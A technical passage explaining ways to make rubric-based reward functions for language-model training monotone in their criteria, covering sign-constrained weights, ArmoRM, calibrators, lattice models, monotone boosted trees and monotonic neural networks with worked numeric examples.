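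### Keeping only the signs

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared fitted regressions with models that standardize the predictors, give each the sign an expert expects, and weight them all equally. Equal weights predicted graduate students' grades with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for regression weights tested on new cases. Regression did better at distinguishing neurotic from psychotic patients. Even random weights with the correct signs often predicted better than human judges.

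This works because the exact weights matter less when predictors rise together. In the example of accuracy and thoroughness, any two rewards with non-negative weights have a correlation of at least 0.8, but accuracy minus thoroughness has a correlation of only 0.32 with accuracy alone. A wrong sign therefore changes the ranking much more than an error in a weight's size.

When there are enough data to estimate better weights, equal weights predict less accurately. In the example, they explain 27.8% of the variance, compared with 36% for the non-negative fit. Dawes also studied predictions about people who were not being trained to raise their scores. Two rewards that agree on ordinary responses can differ on the extreme ones that best-of-n or reinforcement learning selects.

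### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights suit varied prompts poorly, since safety matters more for a question about poisons than for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) addresses this with ArmoRM, a reward model built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One part of the model predicts 19 ratings of a response, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity. A second part, the gating network, takes only the prompt as input and produces a weight for each rating. Its last step is a softmax, which converts the raw output aⱼ for each rating j into the weight e^(aⱼ) / Σₖ e^(aₖ), so the weights are always positive and add up to 1.

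For any one prompt, this is a weighted sum with positive weights, so the reward rises whenever one rating rises and the others stay fixed. This guarantee depends on the gating network not taking the response as input. If it did, a response with ratings of 2 and 5 might get weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for a reward of 4.4. If raising the first rating to 3 also moved the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, the reward would fall to 4.0, even though every weight stayed positive.

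Wang and colleagues then found that most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity, so positive weights would favor long answers. Before applying the weights, they subtracted a multiple λⱼ of the verbosity rating from each rating rⱼ, choosing λⱼ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. If gⱼ now stands for the gating weights, the reward becomes

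Σⱼ gⱼrⱼ − (Σⱼ gⱼλⱼ) × verbosity.

The other 18 ratings keep their positive weights, but verbosity's total weight is now its gating weight minus Σⱼ gⱼλⱼ, which can be negative. In *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the documentation for the released model, Wang and colleagues give an example in which it is. For a request for synonyms of "beautiful", the three largest weights are 0.199 on code complexity, −0.109 on verbosity and 0.079 on instruction following. (Code complexity is an odd thing to reward in a list of synonyms, which shows how little a correct sign says about whether a weight is sensible.)

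After the correction, ArmoRM is therefore only partially monotone. If we treat verbosity as a free input, which seems reasonable, the guarantee for the other ratings still holds, but only between responses with equal verbosity ratings. In the synonym example, a response that gains one point on instruction following gets a lower reward if its verbosity rating rises by more than 0.72, on the model's internal scales. This could easily happen, because better answers are often longer. The multiples λⱼ are also the same for every prompt, including prompts that ask for a long answer.

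### Adapting weights without changing their signs

Some methods from 2026 update the weights and keep them non-negative by construction. *MetaRubric* sorts criteria into four levels of severity and gives each level a positive base weight ω. Training then adjusts the weight of each group of criteria through a number τ:

w = ω × e^τ.

The exponential is always positive, so no adjustment can reverse a sign or remove a criterion. After each stage of training, τ rises for the groups of criteria that the language model fails more often than average and falls for the others. If the base weights were 1, 2, 4 and 8, the method's limit on τ would let a weight at most double or halve. That alone would allow an optional item to rise to 2 while a more important one fell to 1, so *MetaRubric* also requires the weights to stay in order of severity. The adjustments only direct training toward whatever the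 model currently gets wrong, so they don't estimate what people value.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, estimate what a person values by asking about hypothetical outcomes. Their method starts with all weights between 0 and 1. Each answer rules out the weights inconsistent with it, and the method picks the next question to cut the remaining region roughly in half. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of criteria. The starting range fixes the signs before the first question, so Shi and Knox advise starting from weights between −1 and 1 if some might be negative. The method treats every answer as correct, so one careless answer can permanently exclude the person's true weights.

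## Calibrated curves and lattice models

A weighted sum gives the same credit for every extra point on a criterion. Raising a response's thoroughness from 0 to 1 adds as much reward as raising it from 4 to 5, whether or not the response is accurate. People often judge differently. Learned curves let the gain depend on the criterion's current score, and lattices let it depend on the other criteria. Both can still guarantee monotonicity.

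### One curve per criterion

The simplest extension is the generalized additive model, which replaces each weighted score with a learned curve:

reward = c₁(s₁) + c₂(s₂) + … + cₖ(sₖ).

Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, represent each curve with a calibrator, a piecewise-linear function of one input. The developer fixes a set of input values, called knots, and training determines the curve's height at each one. The curve is straight between knots, so it never falls as long as it is at least as high at each knot as at the one before. The researchers usually find that 5 to 50 knots work best, and they space them so that each segment covers about the same number of training examples.

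The table compares a calibrator for thoroughness with a single weight of 0.2.

| Thoroughness score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrator | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight of 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The calibrator saturates, so the first point of thoroughness adds 0.5 and the fifth adds nothing. No single weight can do this. A weight of 0.5 would give the right credit for the first point but 2.5 for all five, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. Saturation also partly addresses the concern about answers with too many caveats or examples, because the curve can at least stop rewarding the excess.

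Cotter and colleagues found a curve like this in their model of luxury-goods sales. The calibrator for the length of a customer review was flat up to 25 words, rose between 25 and 50, and was flat again beyond that. Only about a quarter of the reviews were in the range where length made a difference.

Calibrators are also flat outside the range of their knots, because the model clips inputs to that range. If a criterion counts citations and the last knot is at the highest count in the training data, a language model earns no extra reward for adding citations beyond that count.

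Fitting these curves to comparisons requires only the sign-constrained regression described above. Let δₖ be the rise of the curve over segment k, and let uₖ be the fraction of that segment that lies below the response's score. With knots at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a score of 3.4 gives u = (1, 1, 1, 0.4, 0), and the curve is

c(s) = c(0) + δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ + … + δ₅u₅.

The curve never falls if every δₖ is at least zero. The developer therefore fits five non-negative weights for thoroughness instead of one, and the problem remains convex. The starting height c(0) cancels out of every comparison.

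### Interactions between criteria

An additive model still gives the same credit for clarity whether the answer is right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues encountered this limitation in their 2015 work on matching business listings. Two pizza places at one address may be different businesses if one has replaced the other. Two Starbucks cafés across the street from each other share a name but are also different businesses. A match on name therefore means more when the location also matches, and a linear model did poorly on the task.

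A lattice can represent such interactions. It stores the function's value at each point of a grid and interpolates in between. In the simplest case, with two criteria scaled from 0 to 1, the grid points are the four corners of a square. Suppose training has produced these rewards at the corners:

| | Inaccurate (0) | Accurate (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear (0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clear (1) | 0.3 | 1.0 |

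Let s₁ be the score for clarity and s₂ the score for accuracy, and write θ₁₀ for the value at the corner where s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 0. Bilinear interpolation gives

f(s₁, s₂) = θ₀₀(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + θ₁₀s₁(1 − s₂) + θ₀₁(1 − s₁)s₂ + θ₁₁s₁s₂.

The four products that multiply the corner values add up to 1, and each grows as the response gets closer to the corresponding corner. At the center of the square, where both scores are 0.5, each product is 0.25, so the reward is (0 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.0)/4 = 0.45. For a fairly clear but mostly inaccurate response, with scores of 0.8 and 0.25, the products are 0.15, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.20, and the reward is 0.405. TensorFlow's guide to its lattice library compares the corner values to the heights of four poles with a cloth pulled tight over them.

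In this lattice, changing a response from unclear to clear adds 0.3 to its reward if it is inaccurate and 0.5 if it is accurate.

### Why checking the corners is enough

The slope of the reward in clarity is

∂f/∂s₁ = (1 − s₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + s₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

This slope is a weighted average of the differences along two opposite edges of the square, here 0.3 and 0.5. It equals the first difference when s₂ is 0 and the second when s₂ is 1, so it is nonnegative everywhere if and only if both differences are nonnegative. Comparing neighboring corners is therefore a necessary and sufficient test of monotonicity, and Gupta and colleagues proved this for any number of inputs. With more inputs, the slope in one of them is a weighted average of the differences along all the edges that run in that direction.

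This check is easy to apply to the earlier example, s₁ + s₂ − 1.5s₁s₂, whose reward falls only in part of the square. Its values at the corners are 0, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the drop from 1 to 0.5 violates monotonicity.

Lattices also allow criteria that partly substitute for each other. With corner values of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, meeting either criterion alone is worth 0.7, and meeting the other as well adds only 0.3. Written as a polynomial, this reward is 0.7s₁ + 0.7s₂ − 0.4s₁s₂. It is monotone, but requiring every coefficient to be non-negative would exclude it.

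### Growth with the number of criteria

A lattice with D inputs and two grid values per input has 2ᴰ corners. Half of them have a neighbor one step up in any given input, so monotonicity in one input requires 2ᴰ⁻¹ comparisons, and monotonicity in all D inputs requires D·2ᴰ⁻¹.

| Inputs (D) | Learned values | Monotonicity constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
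| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

A lattice over 20 criteria has about a million values, one for each corner, and there are usually too few data to estimate them all. If a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, every response is exactly at a corner. In that case, 50,000 comparisons involve at most 100,000 corners, and more than 90% of the corners have no data. The monotonicity constraints limit the values at those corners but rarely determine them. For the 89 rubric items that Gaebler and colleagues used, a single lattice would need about 6 × 10²⁶ values.

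Gupta and colleagues fill such gaps with a penalty they call torsion, the squared difference between the slopes of parallel edges. In the example above, the edges for clarity rise by 0.3 and 0.5, so their torsion is 0.04. A strong penalty pushes the lattice toward a weighted sum, leaving only the interactions that the data clearly support.

Adding grid values makes a lattice more flexible but much larger. A smaller alternative is to pass each input through a calibrator first and keep two grid values per input. In a five-input model that scored how well advertisements matched search queries, this reduced the number of learned values from 1,024 to 57 with no loss of accuracy.

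Computing the output of a large lattice is quick if the model interpolates from only a few corners. Simplex interpolation sorts the scores from highest to lowest and uses D + 1 corners. With two criteria and s₁ above s₂, it gives

f(s₁, s₂) = θ₀₀(1 − s₁) + θ₁₀(s₁ − s₂) + θ₁₁s₂.

For the response with scores of 0.8 and 0.25, this is 0.415, close to the bilinear value of 0.405. The same comparisons between neighboring corners guarantee monotonicity. With 20 inputs, the calculation uses 21 of the million corners. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, it took two microseconds on an ordinary processor. At that size, the obstacles are storage, training and lack of data.

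### Keeping the constraints during training

Gupta and colleagues also describe how to train a lattice on pairs, where one item should score above the other. With the logistic loss, this becomes the constrained Bradley–Terry fit described earlier, with a lattice f in place of the weighted sum. The constraints require that raising one criterion never lowers the corner value. For fixed scores, f is a weighted sum of the corner values, so this problem is convex too. Learning calibrators at the same time makes the problem non-convex, so training may settle on a fit that isn't the best one, but the constraints still guarantee monotonicity.

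The usual training method is projected stochastic gradient descent. It is a version of the projected gradient descent used for sign constraints, but it uses only a few random training examples at each step. The projection replaces the learned values with the closest ones that satisfy the constraints. If a step leaves the knots of a calibrator at heights of 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the middle two are in the wrong order, and the projection moves both to 0.45.

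Projection is harder for a lattice because each corner takes part in up to D constraints, so fixing one violation can cause another. Gupta and colleagues found a full projection after every step impractical, so they follow the gradient until the corner values reach a constraint, then continue only in directions that don't violate it. The values can get stuck this way, but later random steps usually free them. With 16 inputs, one pass through 20,000 examples took about five minutes, and enforcing the constraints took most of that time.

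Another method, LightTouch, penalizes violations of a random sample of the constraints at each training step and projects onto the full set of constraints only once, at the end. Models saved partway through training may therefore not be monotone.

### Many small lattices

Canini, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, avoid the exponential growth by adding up many small lattices that each use only a few inputs:

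F(s) = α₀ + α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + … + α_L f_L(s).

If every lattice is monotone and every weight α₁, …, α_L is at least zero, the sum is monotone. For 20 criteria, 50 five-input lattices have 1,600 corner values and 4,000 constraints in total, while a single lattice over all 20 has about a million corner values and ten million constraints.

These conditions are stricter than necessary. If one lattice lowers the reward by 0.1 when accuracy improves and another always raises it by 0.3, their sum is still monotone in accuracy, but the method excludes it.

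Two criteria can interact only if some lattice contains both, so it matters how the criteria are grouped. The simplest approach is to choose the groups at random, perhaps several times, and keep the ensemble that predicts best. Canini and colleagues' Crystals algorithm instead starts by training a small lattice on every pair of criteria and measuring its torsion. It then puts the pairs with the strongest interactions into the same lattices, giving a pair less credit each time it reappears so that the lattices stay varied. The number of pairs to train rises from only 190 with 20 criteria to 3,916 with 89.

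They also proved that an ensemble whose members share calibrators is equivalent to one large lattice on all the inputs. Such an ensemble is therefore a restricted version of the large lattice, and it needs less data. When there are few inputs, merging the members can save space. In one problem with 14 inputs, 300 lattices with nine inputs each had 153,600 values in total, and the merged lattice had 16,384. Merging also lets a developer test exactly whether an ensemble is monotonic when some of its members aren't, by comparing neighboring corners of the merged lattice.

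### Deep lattice networks

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that stacks several layers of calibrators, weighted sums and groups of lattices. The weighted sums learn which mixtures of the inputs each lattice should receive, so nobody has to assign inputs to lattices in advance.

The whole network is monotone because a monotone function of a monotone function is monotone. Suppose an intermediate value g never falls when accuracy rises, and the reward h never falls when g rises. Then more accuracy can't lower h. The effect of accuracy on the reward through g is the slope of h in g times the slope of g in accuracy, and neither slope is negative. If accuracy affects the reward through several intermediate values, the total effect is the sum of these products, so it can't be negative either.

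For partial monotonicity, the network tracks which intermediate values depend on a constrained input. In the weighted sums, the weights on constrained inputs must be at least zero, while separate weights on free inputs can have either sign. If a lattice receives at least one constrained input, every later layer must be monotone in that lattice's output. A free input such as length can still lower the reward, because the output of a lattice that combines length with accuracy can decrease as length increases.

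Stacking lattices directly is less useful than putting calibrators and weighted sums between them, which adds flexibility. Seungil You and colleagues proved that if the first lattices share no inputs and all the lattices use the multilinear formula, the stack is equivalent to a single lattice. With simplex interpolation, a large enough network of weighted sums followed by two layers of lattices can approximate any partially monotone function on inputs between 0 and 1.

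One of their experiments is similar to the second step of a rubric-based reward. They predicted human raters' scores for candidate results from ten inputs, all constrained to be monotone, using nearly 1.6 million training examples. A Crystals ensemble with 1,980 parameters had almost the same error as the deep network with 81,601, so an ensemble may well be enough for a rubric of about ten criteria. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses deep lattice networks to forecast cumulative probabilities, which must also be monotone.

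*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) criticizes lattices for requiring too much computation with many inputs and for being so rigid that they produce step-like, unintuitive responses. Using small lattices largely solves the first problem. On the second, a lattice's output is continuous, but its slope can change abruptly at a knot or grid point. A developer who finds such a kink implausible can add knots or use a penalty to smooth the curve.

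### Other constraints on shape

Developers can impose further requirements in the same way, as inequalities between learned values. One is diminishing returns, where each further improvement adds no more than the last. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues give the example of a renter who strongly prefers an apartment of 60 square meters to one of 50, but only slightly prefers 100 to 90. A calibrator has diminishing returns if the slopes of its successive segments are never negative and never increase. The thoroughness curve above meets this requirement, since its successive rises are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.

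*Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor et al., 2020) adds constraints on pairs of inputs. Under monotonic dominance, an extra point on one input must raise the output at least as much as an extra point on another. (Dominance here is between inputs, not between responses.) In a weighted sum, accuracy dominates formatting if its weight is at least as large. In an additive model, the flattest part of the accuracy curve must be at least as steep as the steepest part of the formatting curve, which rules out most saturating curves for accuracy. The paper therefore also defines a looser version, range dominance, which requires only that moving accuracy from its minimum to its maximum change the reward at least as much as moving formatting across its full range. Neither version prevents several minor criteria from together outweighing a major one.

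Trust constraints apply when one input measures how reliable another is. Narayan and Zhao give the example of a coffee shop's average rating, which should count for more when it comes from many reviews. A reward could likewise give more weight to an accuracy score when the judge has checked more of the answer's claims. In the Edgeworth version, the slope in one input never decreases as the other rises. The lattice for clarity and accuracy satisfies this because clarity adds 0.3 at low accuracy and 0.5 at high accuracy. In the trapezoid version, greater reliability raises the output when the measurement is at its maximum and lowers it when the measurement is at its minimum. The reliability input therefore can't be constrained to be monotonic, since increasing it sometimes lowers the reward.

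The same family includes a constraint that gives a curve a single peak, for properties with an ideal point.

### Monotone trees

Boosted trees can also satisfy monotonicity constraints. Each tree uses splits, such as whether accuracy is above 3, to divide responses into groups, and assigns one value to each final group, or leaf. The prediction is the sum of the trees' values, so it is monotone if every tree is. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compares three widely used libraries, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which all enforce the constraint by restricting the splits a tree can make. The constraints apply only to numerical inputs, because categories have no natural order. In XGBoost, the developer marks each input as 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing or 0 for unconstrained.

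When a tree splits on accuracy, the more accurate side must get at least as high a value as the other, but later splits on either side can reverse the order. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, explain how LightGBM prevented this at the time and why its rule was too strict. Their example can be restated with accuracy as the constrained input and clarity as the free one. A first split gives less accurate responses 0.3 and more accurate ones 0.6. A second split divides the more accurate responses into unclear ones, with 0.5, and clear ones, with 0.8. For clear but less accurate responses, the best fit to the data is 0.7.

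LightGBM used the midpoint of the first two values, 0.45, as the upper limit for every leaf on the less accurate side, so the clear but less accurate responses got 0.45. The researchers' faster method sets the limit at 0.5, the lowest value currently on the more accurate side. Their slower method compares only leaves that can contain responses with the same clarity. The limit for the clear but less accurate responses is then 0.8, so they can get 0.7 without violating monotonicity. The slower method can take up to twice as long as LightGBM's rule in extreme cases.

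Constraints can also leave a tree shallower than it needs to be. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the library's faster training methods consider only a limited number of possible splits, and the tree stops growing if the constraint rules out all of them. The documentation recommends letting these methods consider more splits.

Another drawback of trees as rewards is that their output is constant within each leaf, so a small improvement in accuracy often leaves the reward unchanged. When Gupta and colleagues ranked advertisements using boosted trees with a single split each, many advertisements tied, and small input errors made scores jump for items near a split. With such a reward, best-of-n would choose arbitrarily among tied responses, and reinforcement learning would get no signal from improvements too small to cross a split.

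## Monotonic neural networks

Neural networks rarely produce the ties that trees do, because a small change in an input usually changes the output slightly. They can also take thousands of inputs, such as the embedding of a prompt, which is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. A lattice over that many inputs would be impossible to store. But an ordinary network doesn't guarantee the direction of any effect, so developers have to restrict its weights, penalize violations during training, or check the finished network.

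### Non-negative weights

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function called the activation. The most common activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

If all the weights are non-negative and the activation function is non-decreasing, every layer is monotone in its inputs. The whole network is then monotone because, as in a deep lattice network, it is a composition of monotone layers. The biases can have either sign because they don't depend on the inputs.

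*Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) traces this technique to 1993. To keep a weight non-negative, developers can train an unrestricted number v and use v² as the weight, as in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026). Using |v| or e^v also works. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the network without the projection step that lattices need.

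### Why ReLU rewards can only be convex

With ReLU units, requiring non-negative weights also excludes monotone functions that are not convex. A function of one input is convex if its slope never decreases as the input rises. ReLU is convex, since its slope is 0 below zero and 1 above. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function. Applying ReLU to a convex function takes the larger of that function and zero, which is also convex. So every unit computes a convex function of the criteria, and so does the whole network.

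Such a network can't represent diminishing returns. In the thoroughness curve above, the first point adds 0.50 to the reward and the fifth adds nothing, but a convex reward must add at least as much for the fifth point as for the first. A larger network doesn't help. When Runje and Shankaranarayana fitted the curve x³ between −1 and 1, increasing the network from 2 to 32 units didn't significantly improve the fit on the half where the slope decreases.

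The limit also affects trade-offs between criteria. A convex function's value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Suppose response A scores 5 on accuracy and 1 on clarity, B scores 1 and 5, and C scores 3 on both. C is midway between A and B, so it can never get a higher reward than both of them, even if every annotator prefers it. (A weighted sum has the same limitation.)

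Bounded activations avoid this problem. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), is convex below zero and concave above it. Hennie Daniels and Marina Velikova proved in 2010 that sigmoid networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region, using at most as many hidden layers as there are inputs. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) reduced the number of layers to four for networks whose units output only 0 or 1. It also proved that monotone networks can need many more units than unrestricted ones to approximate the same function.

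Sigmoid networks with non-negative weights are hard to train. A sigmoid layer's outputs all lie between 0 and 1, so no terms cancel when the next layer adds them up with non-negative weights. The sums become large, which puts the next sigmoids on the nearly flat part of their curve, where the gradients used for training are close to zero.

### Repairs from 1997 to 2023

Joseph Sill's min-max network of 1997 escapes convexity without sigmoids. It computes many weighted sums with non-negative weights, divides them into groups, takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum across groups. Neither operation can lower the output when an input rises, and the minimum allows slopes to decrease. With one sum in each group, for instance, the network can represent

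reward = min(0.5s, 0.3 + 0.2s, 1),

which rises by 0.5 for the first point, by 0.2 per point after that, and levels off at a score of 3.5. According to *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018), Sill kept the weights positive by exponentiating them. For any given response, a single weighted sum determines the output, so each training example adjusts only that sum's weights. Runje and Shankaranarayana call such networks very difficult to train.

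Deep lattice networks followed in 2017. Two years later, Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, started from the fact that a function always rises if its slope is always positive. They train a network f to give the slope, force its output to be positive, and integrate:

F(s) = F(0) + ∫₀ˢ f(t) dt.

The weights inside f can have any sign, so f can learn a slope that starts high and shrinks, which gives F diminishing returns. Each evaluation is slower, because approximating the integral requires running f at many points between 0 and s.

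Wehenkel and Louppe designed this method for models of probability distributions, which need invertible functions. Its main limitation for a reward is that it guarantees monotonicity in only one input. The slope network can take other inputs as well, but F may fall when one of those rises. A developer with several criteria can add up one integral per criterion, but the sum can't represent interactions between them.

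Runje and Shankaranarayana returned to non-negative weights and changed the activations. Some units in each layer use ReLU. Others use its point reflection, which is the same graph turned half a circle around the origin. For any activation σ, the reflection is

σ*(z) = −σ(−z),

so for ReLU it is min(0, z), which is concave. A third set of units uses a clipped line that equals z between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Reflected units can represent saturation: 1 + min(0, s − 1) rises until s reaches 1 and then stays flat. The proof that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function uses only the clipped units. In practice the researchers found that networks with few clipped units trained better, and that far fewer layers than the proof allows were enough. The developer still has to decide how many units of each kind to use.

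Another approach, from *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), limits how steep the network can be and then tilts it upward. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, develop it further. Let g be a network whose slope in each input always lies between −λ and λ. Then

f(s) = g(s) + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

has a slope between 0 and 2λ in every criterion. If λ is 0.5 and noise has given g a slope of −0.4 in clarity somewhere, f still has a slope of 0.1 there. To bound g, Nolte and colleagues rescale the weights in each layer during training. They also replace ReLU with an activation that sorts the units' values in small groups, because ReLU reduces slopes too much for the network to use its full range.

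The developer has to choose λ, and a value that is too small limits how much an important criterion can raise the reward. The bound also ensures that a small change in any input changes the reward only slightly. The LHCb particle physics experiment at CERN uses such a network to decide which collisions to record. The physicists wanted unusual events to score higher, but couldn't include every interesting kind in their simulated training data. Monotonicity is useful there for the same reason as in reinforcement learning, because the guarantee holds outside the training data.

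### Four layers are enough

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that the clipped units are unnecessary. An activation saturates on the side where it levels off, so ReLU saturates on the left and its reflection on the right. A network with four layers of non-negative weights can match any monotone function as closely as desired at any finite number of points, if the three monotone activations between the layers alternate between saturating on the left and on the right. Because both the network and the target function are monotone, matching a continuous target on a fine enough grid also approximates it between the grid points.

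The proof constructs the network. Take n responses whose target rewards are all different and consistent with monotonicity, and number them from the lowest reward to the highest. The version with ReLU, reflected ReLU and ReLU works as follows:

1. The first layer compares pairs. If response j should get a higher reward than response i, it must score higher on at least one criterion, since otherwise monotonicity would give i at least as much. Some weighted sum with non-negative weights is therefore higher for j, and a unit with very large weights can be zero for i and positive for j.
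2. The second layer has one unit per response. Unit i combines the comparisons between i and all the responses above it. It is negative for response i and zero for every response above i.
3. The third layer also has one unit per response. Unit i combines the second-layer units of all the responses below i. It is positive for response i and everything above it, and zero for everything below.
4. The output layer adds up the steps between successive rewards. With targets of 1, 2 and 4, it starts from 1, adds 1 if the second unit is on and adds 2 if the third is on. The steps are never negative, so neither are the weights.

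For 100 responses, this construction can need 4,950 first-layer units, one for each pair. The theorem therefore shows what the network can represent, but not how large it must be in practice or whether training will find a good fit.

A second result follows by point reflection. Suppose two successive layers have only non-positive weights, written −A and −B, where A and B contain no negative numbers. Together they compute

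−Bσ(−As + b) = B × [−σ(−(As − b))] = Bσ*(As − b).

Two consecutive layers with non-positive weights are equivalent to two layers with non-negative weights in which the activation between them, σ(s), is replaced by its reflection, −σ(−s). Applying this to the first two and last two layers of a four-layer network reflects the first and third activations and leaves the second unchanged. A four-layer ReLU network with no positive weights is therefore equivalent to one with non-negative weights and alternating activations. By the theorem on such alternating networks, it can approximate any continuous monotone function, whereas ReLU networks with no *negative* weights can represent only convex ones. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − s) uses only negative weights and increases until s = 1, then stays constant, which a convex function cannot do.

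This network is still awkward to train. If the criterion scores run from 0 to 5 and the biases start at zero, every weighted sum in the first layer is zero or negative. ReLU then outputs only zeros, and training gets no gradient. Sartor and colleagues avoid this by letting the sign of each weight choose its activation. A layer with input x computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) can only fall or stay the same, and a negative weight turns the fall into a rise. The layer is therefore monotone whatever the weights are. With ReLU, a positive weight contributes a convex piece and a negative weight a concave one, so training settles the mix that Runje and Shankaranarayana had to choose in advance.

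Sartor and colleagues measured the average gradient in newly initialized networks with 128 units per layer, on a problem with one input.

| Network | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |
| Activation chosen by sign, ReLU | 0.010 | 1.259 |

Very small gradients make learning slow and very large ones make it unstable, so the third design is the easiest to train at both depths.

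Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, put a learned curve on every connection, much like a calibrator, and use exponentials to keep all the curves rising. Their network is monotone for all parameter values, whereas an earlier version needed a projection during training.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) introduced max-monotone networks, which extend Sill's design. Each branch takes the maximum of several non-negative weighted sums and passes it through a small, single-input monotone network. One branch uses only the largest input. The network outputs the minimum over the branches. These networks can also approximate any monotone function that is continuous and has bounded slopes.

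Alavi and colleagues used max-monotone networks to prove that physical systems stay safe. Their method looks for a barrier certificate, a function that is low in a system's starting states, high in its unsafe states, and unable to cross a threshold in between as the system evolves. In monotone systems, such as road traffic where more cars now never mean fewer cars later, the certificate can be monotone too. Its highest value in any box of states is then at the top corner, so a computer can check a limited number of corners instead of every state. They certified a model of coupled oscillators with 13,659 variables, based on a power grid, using 13,666 simulator runs. They did not fit the networks to noisy human judgments, so their results don't show how well max-monotone networks would work as rewards.

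### Penalties and certificates

All of these designs guarantee monotonicity by construction, including halfway through training. Sill and Yaser Abu-Mostafa had tried something looser in 1996. They left the network unrestricted and added a penalty for violations to the training loss. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a penalty of this kind:

loss = prediction error + μ × average of max(0, −slope)²,

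summed over the constrained inputs. They estimate the average at 1,024 random points, drawn afresh at every training step.

A penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, because a small violation will remain if it improves the fit enough. Violations can also survive where few sampled points land. Suppose a reward has ten criteria and falls as accuracy rises, but only when all ten scores are in the top fifth of their range. A random point lands there about once in ten million draws, so 10,000 training steps with 1,024 points each would sample the region about once. Yet reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward high scores on every criterion. Many penalties cover even less, because they apply only to the training examples and, as Sartor and colleagues note, generalize poorly beyond them.

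Plotting the finished reward against one criterion at a time can miss violations too. Suppose a response that meets two criteria gets 1.0, one that meets only one of them gets 0.8, and one that meets neither gets 1.2. From the first response, dropping either criterion lowers the reward, so both plots look correct, but dropping both raises it. Liu and colleagues found a real case in a network that predicted reoffending from criminal records and was trained with a monotonicity penalty. For one person, the predicted risk rose with each of the four constrained inputs separately, but a record with lower values on those inputs got a higher risk.

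They therefore check the trained network mathematically. In a ReLU network, the slope depends only on which units are on, meaning above zero. Take

f(s) = ReLU(s) − 0.6 ReLU(s − 1).

The slope is 0 when both units are off, 1 when only the first is on, and 0.4 when both are on. It would be −0.6 if only the second were on, but no score produces that pattern. The lowest slope is therefore 0, so f is monotone despite its negative weight. For larger networks, Liu and colleagues give each unit a binary variable and use a standard mixed-integer linear programming solver to find the lowest slope. If that slope is at least zero, the network is certified as monotone over the whole range of inputs. If not, they multiply μ by ten and train again.

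Certification allows networks that a sign constraint would exclude. One certified network had 100,000 paths from constrained inputs to the output, and the product of the weights was negative on 42,972 of them. Computing time limits certification. Verifying two layers with 100 units in the first took less than four seconds, but an exact solution becomes impractical with around 1,000 on–off variables. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check each pair of layers separately, which requires every pair to be monotone by itself.

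COMET, which Aishwarya Sivaraman and colleagues published in 2020, uses a solver to search for counterexamples, pairs of inputs where the better one gets the lower output. It adds them to the training data with corrected targets. Because some violations can remain, COMET also runs the solver at prediction time and adjusts the output. Nolte and colleagues point out that this takes solver queries for every constrained input, and that the time grows steeply with network size. That would be a serious drawback in reinforcement learning, which may need rewards for millions of responses.

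### Text embeddings and prompt-dependent weights

A reward often needs to depend on the prompt as well as on the criterion scores, but nobody knows in which direction each number in an embedding should move it. The network should therefore be monotone in the scores and free in the embedding. With scores s, embedding e and m units, a simple version is

reward = a₁σ(w₁·s + v₁·e + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·s + vₘ·e + bₘ).

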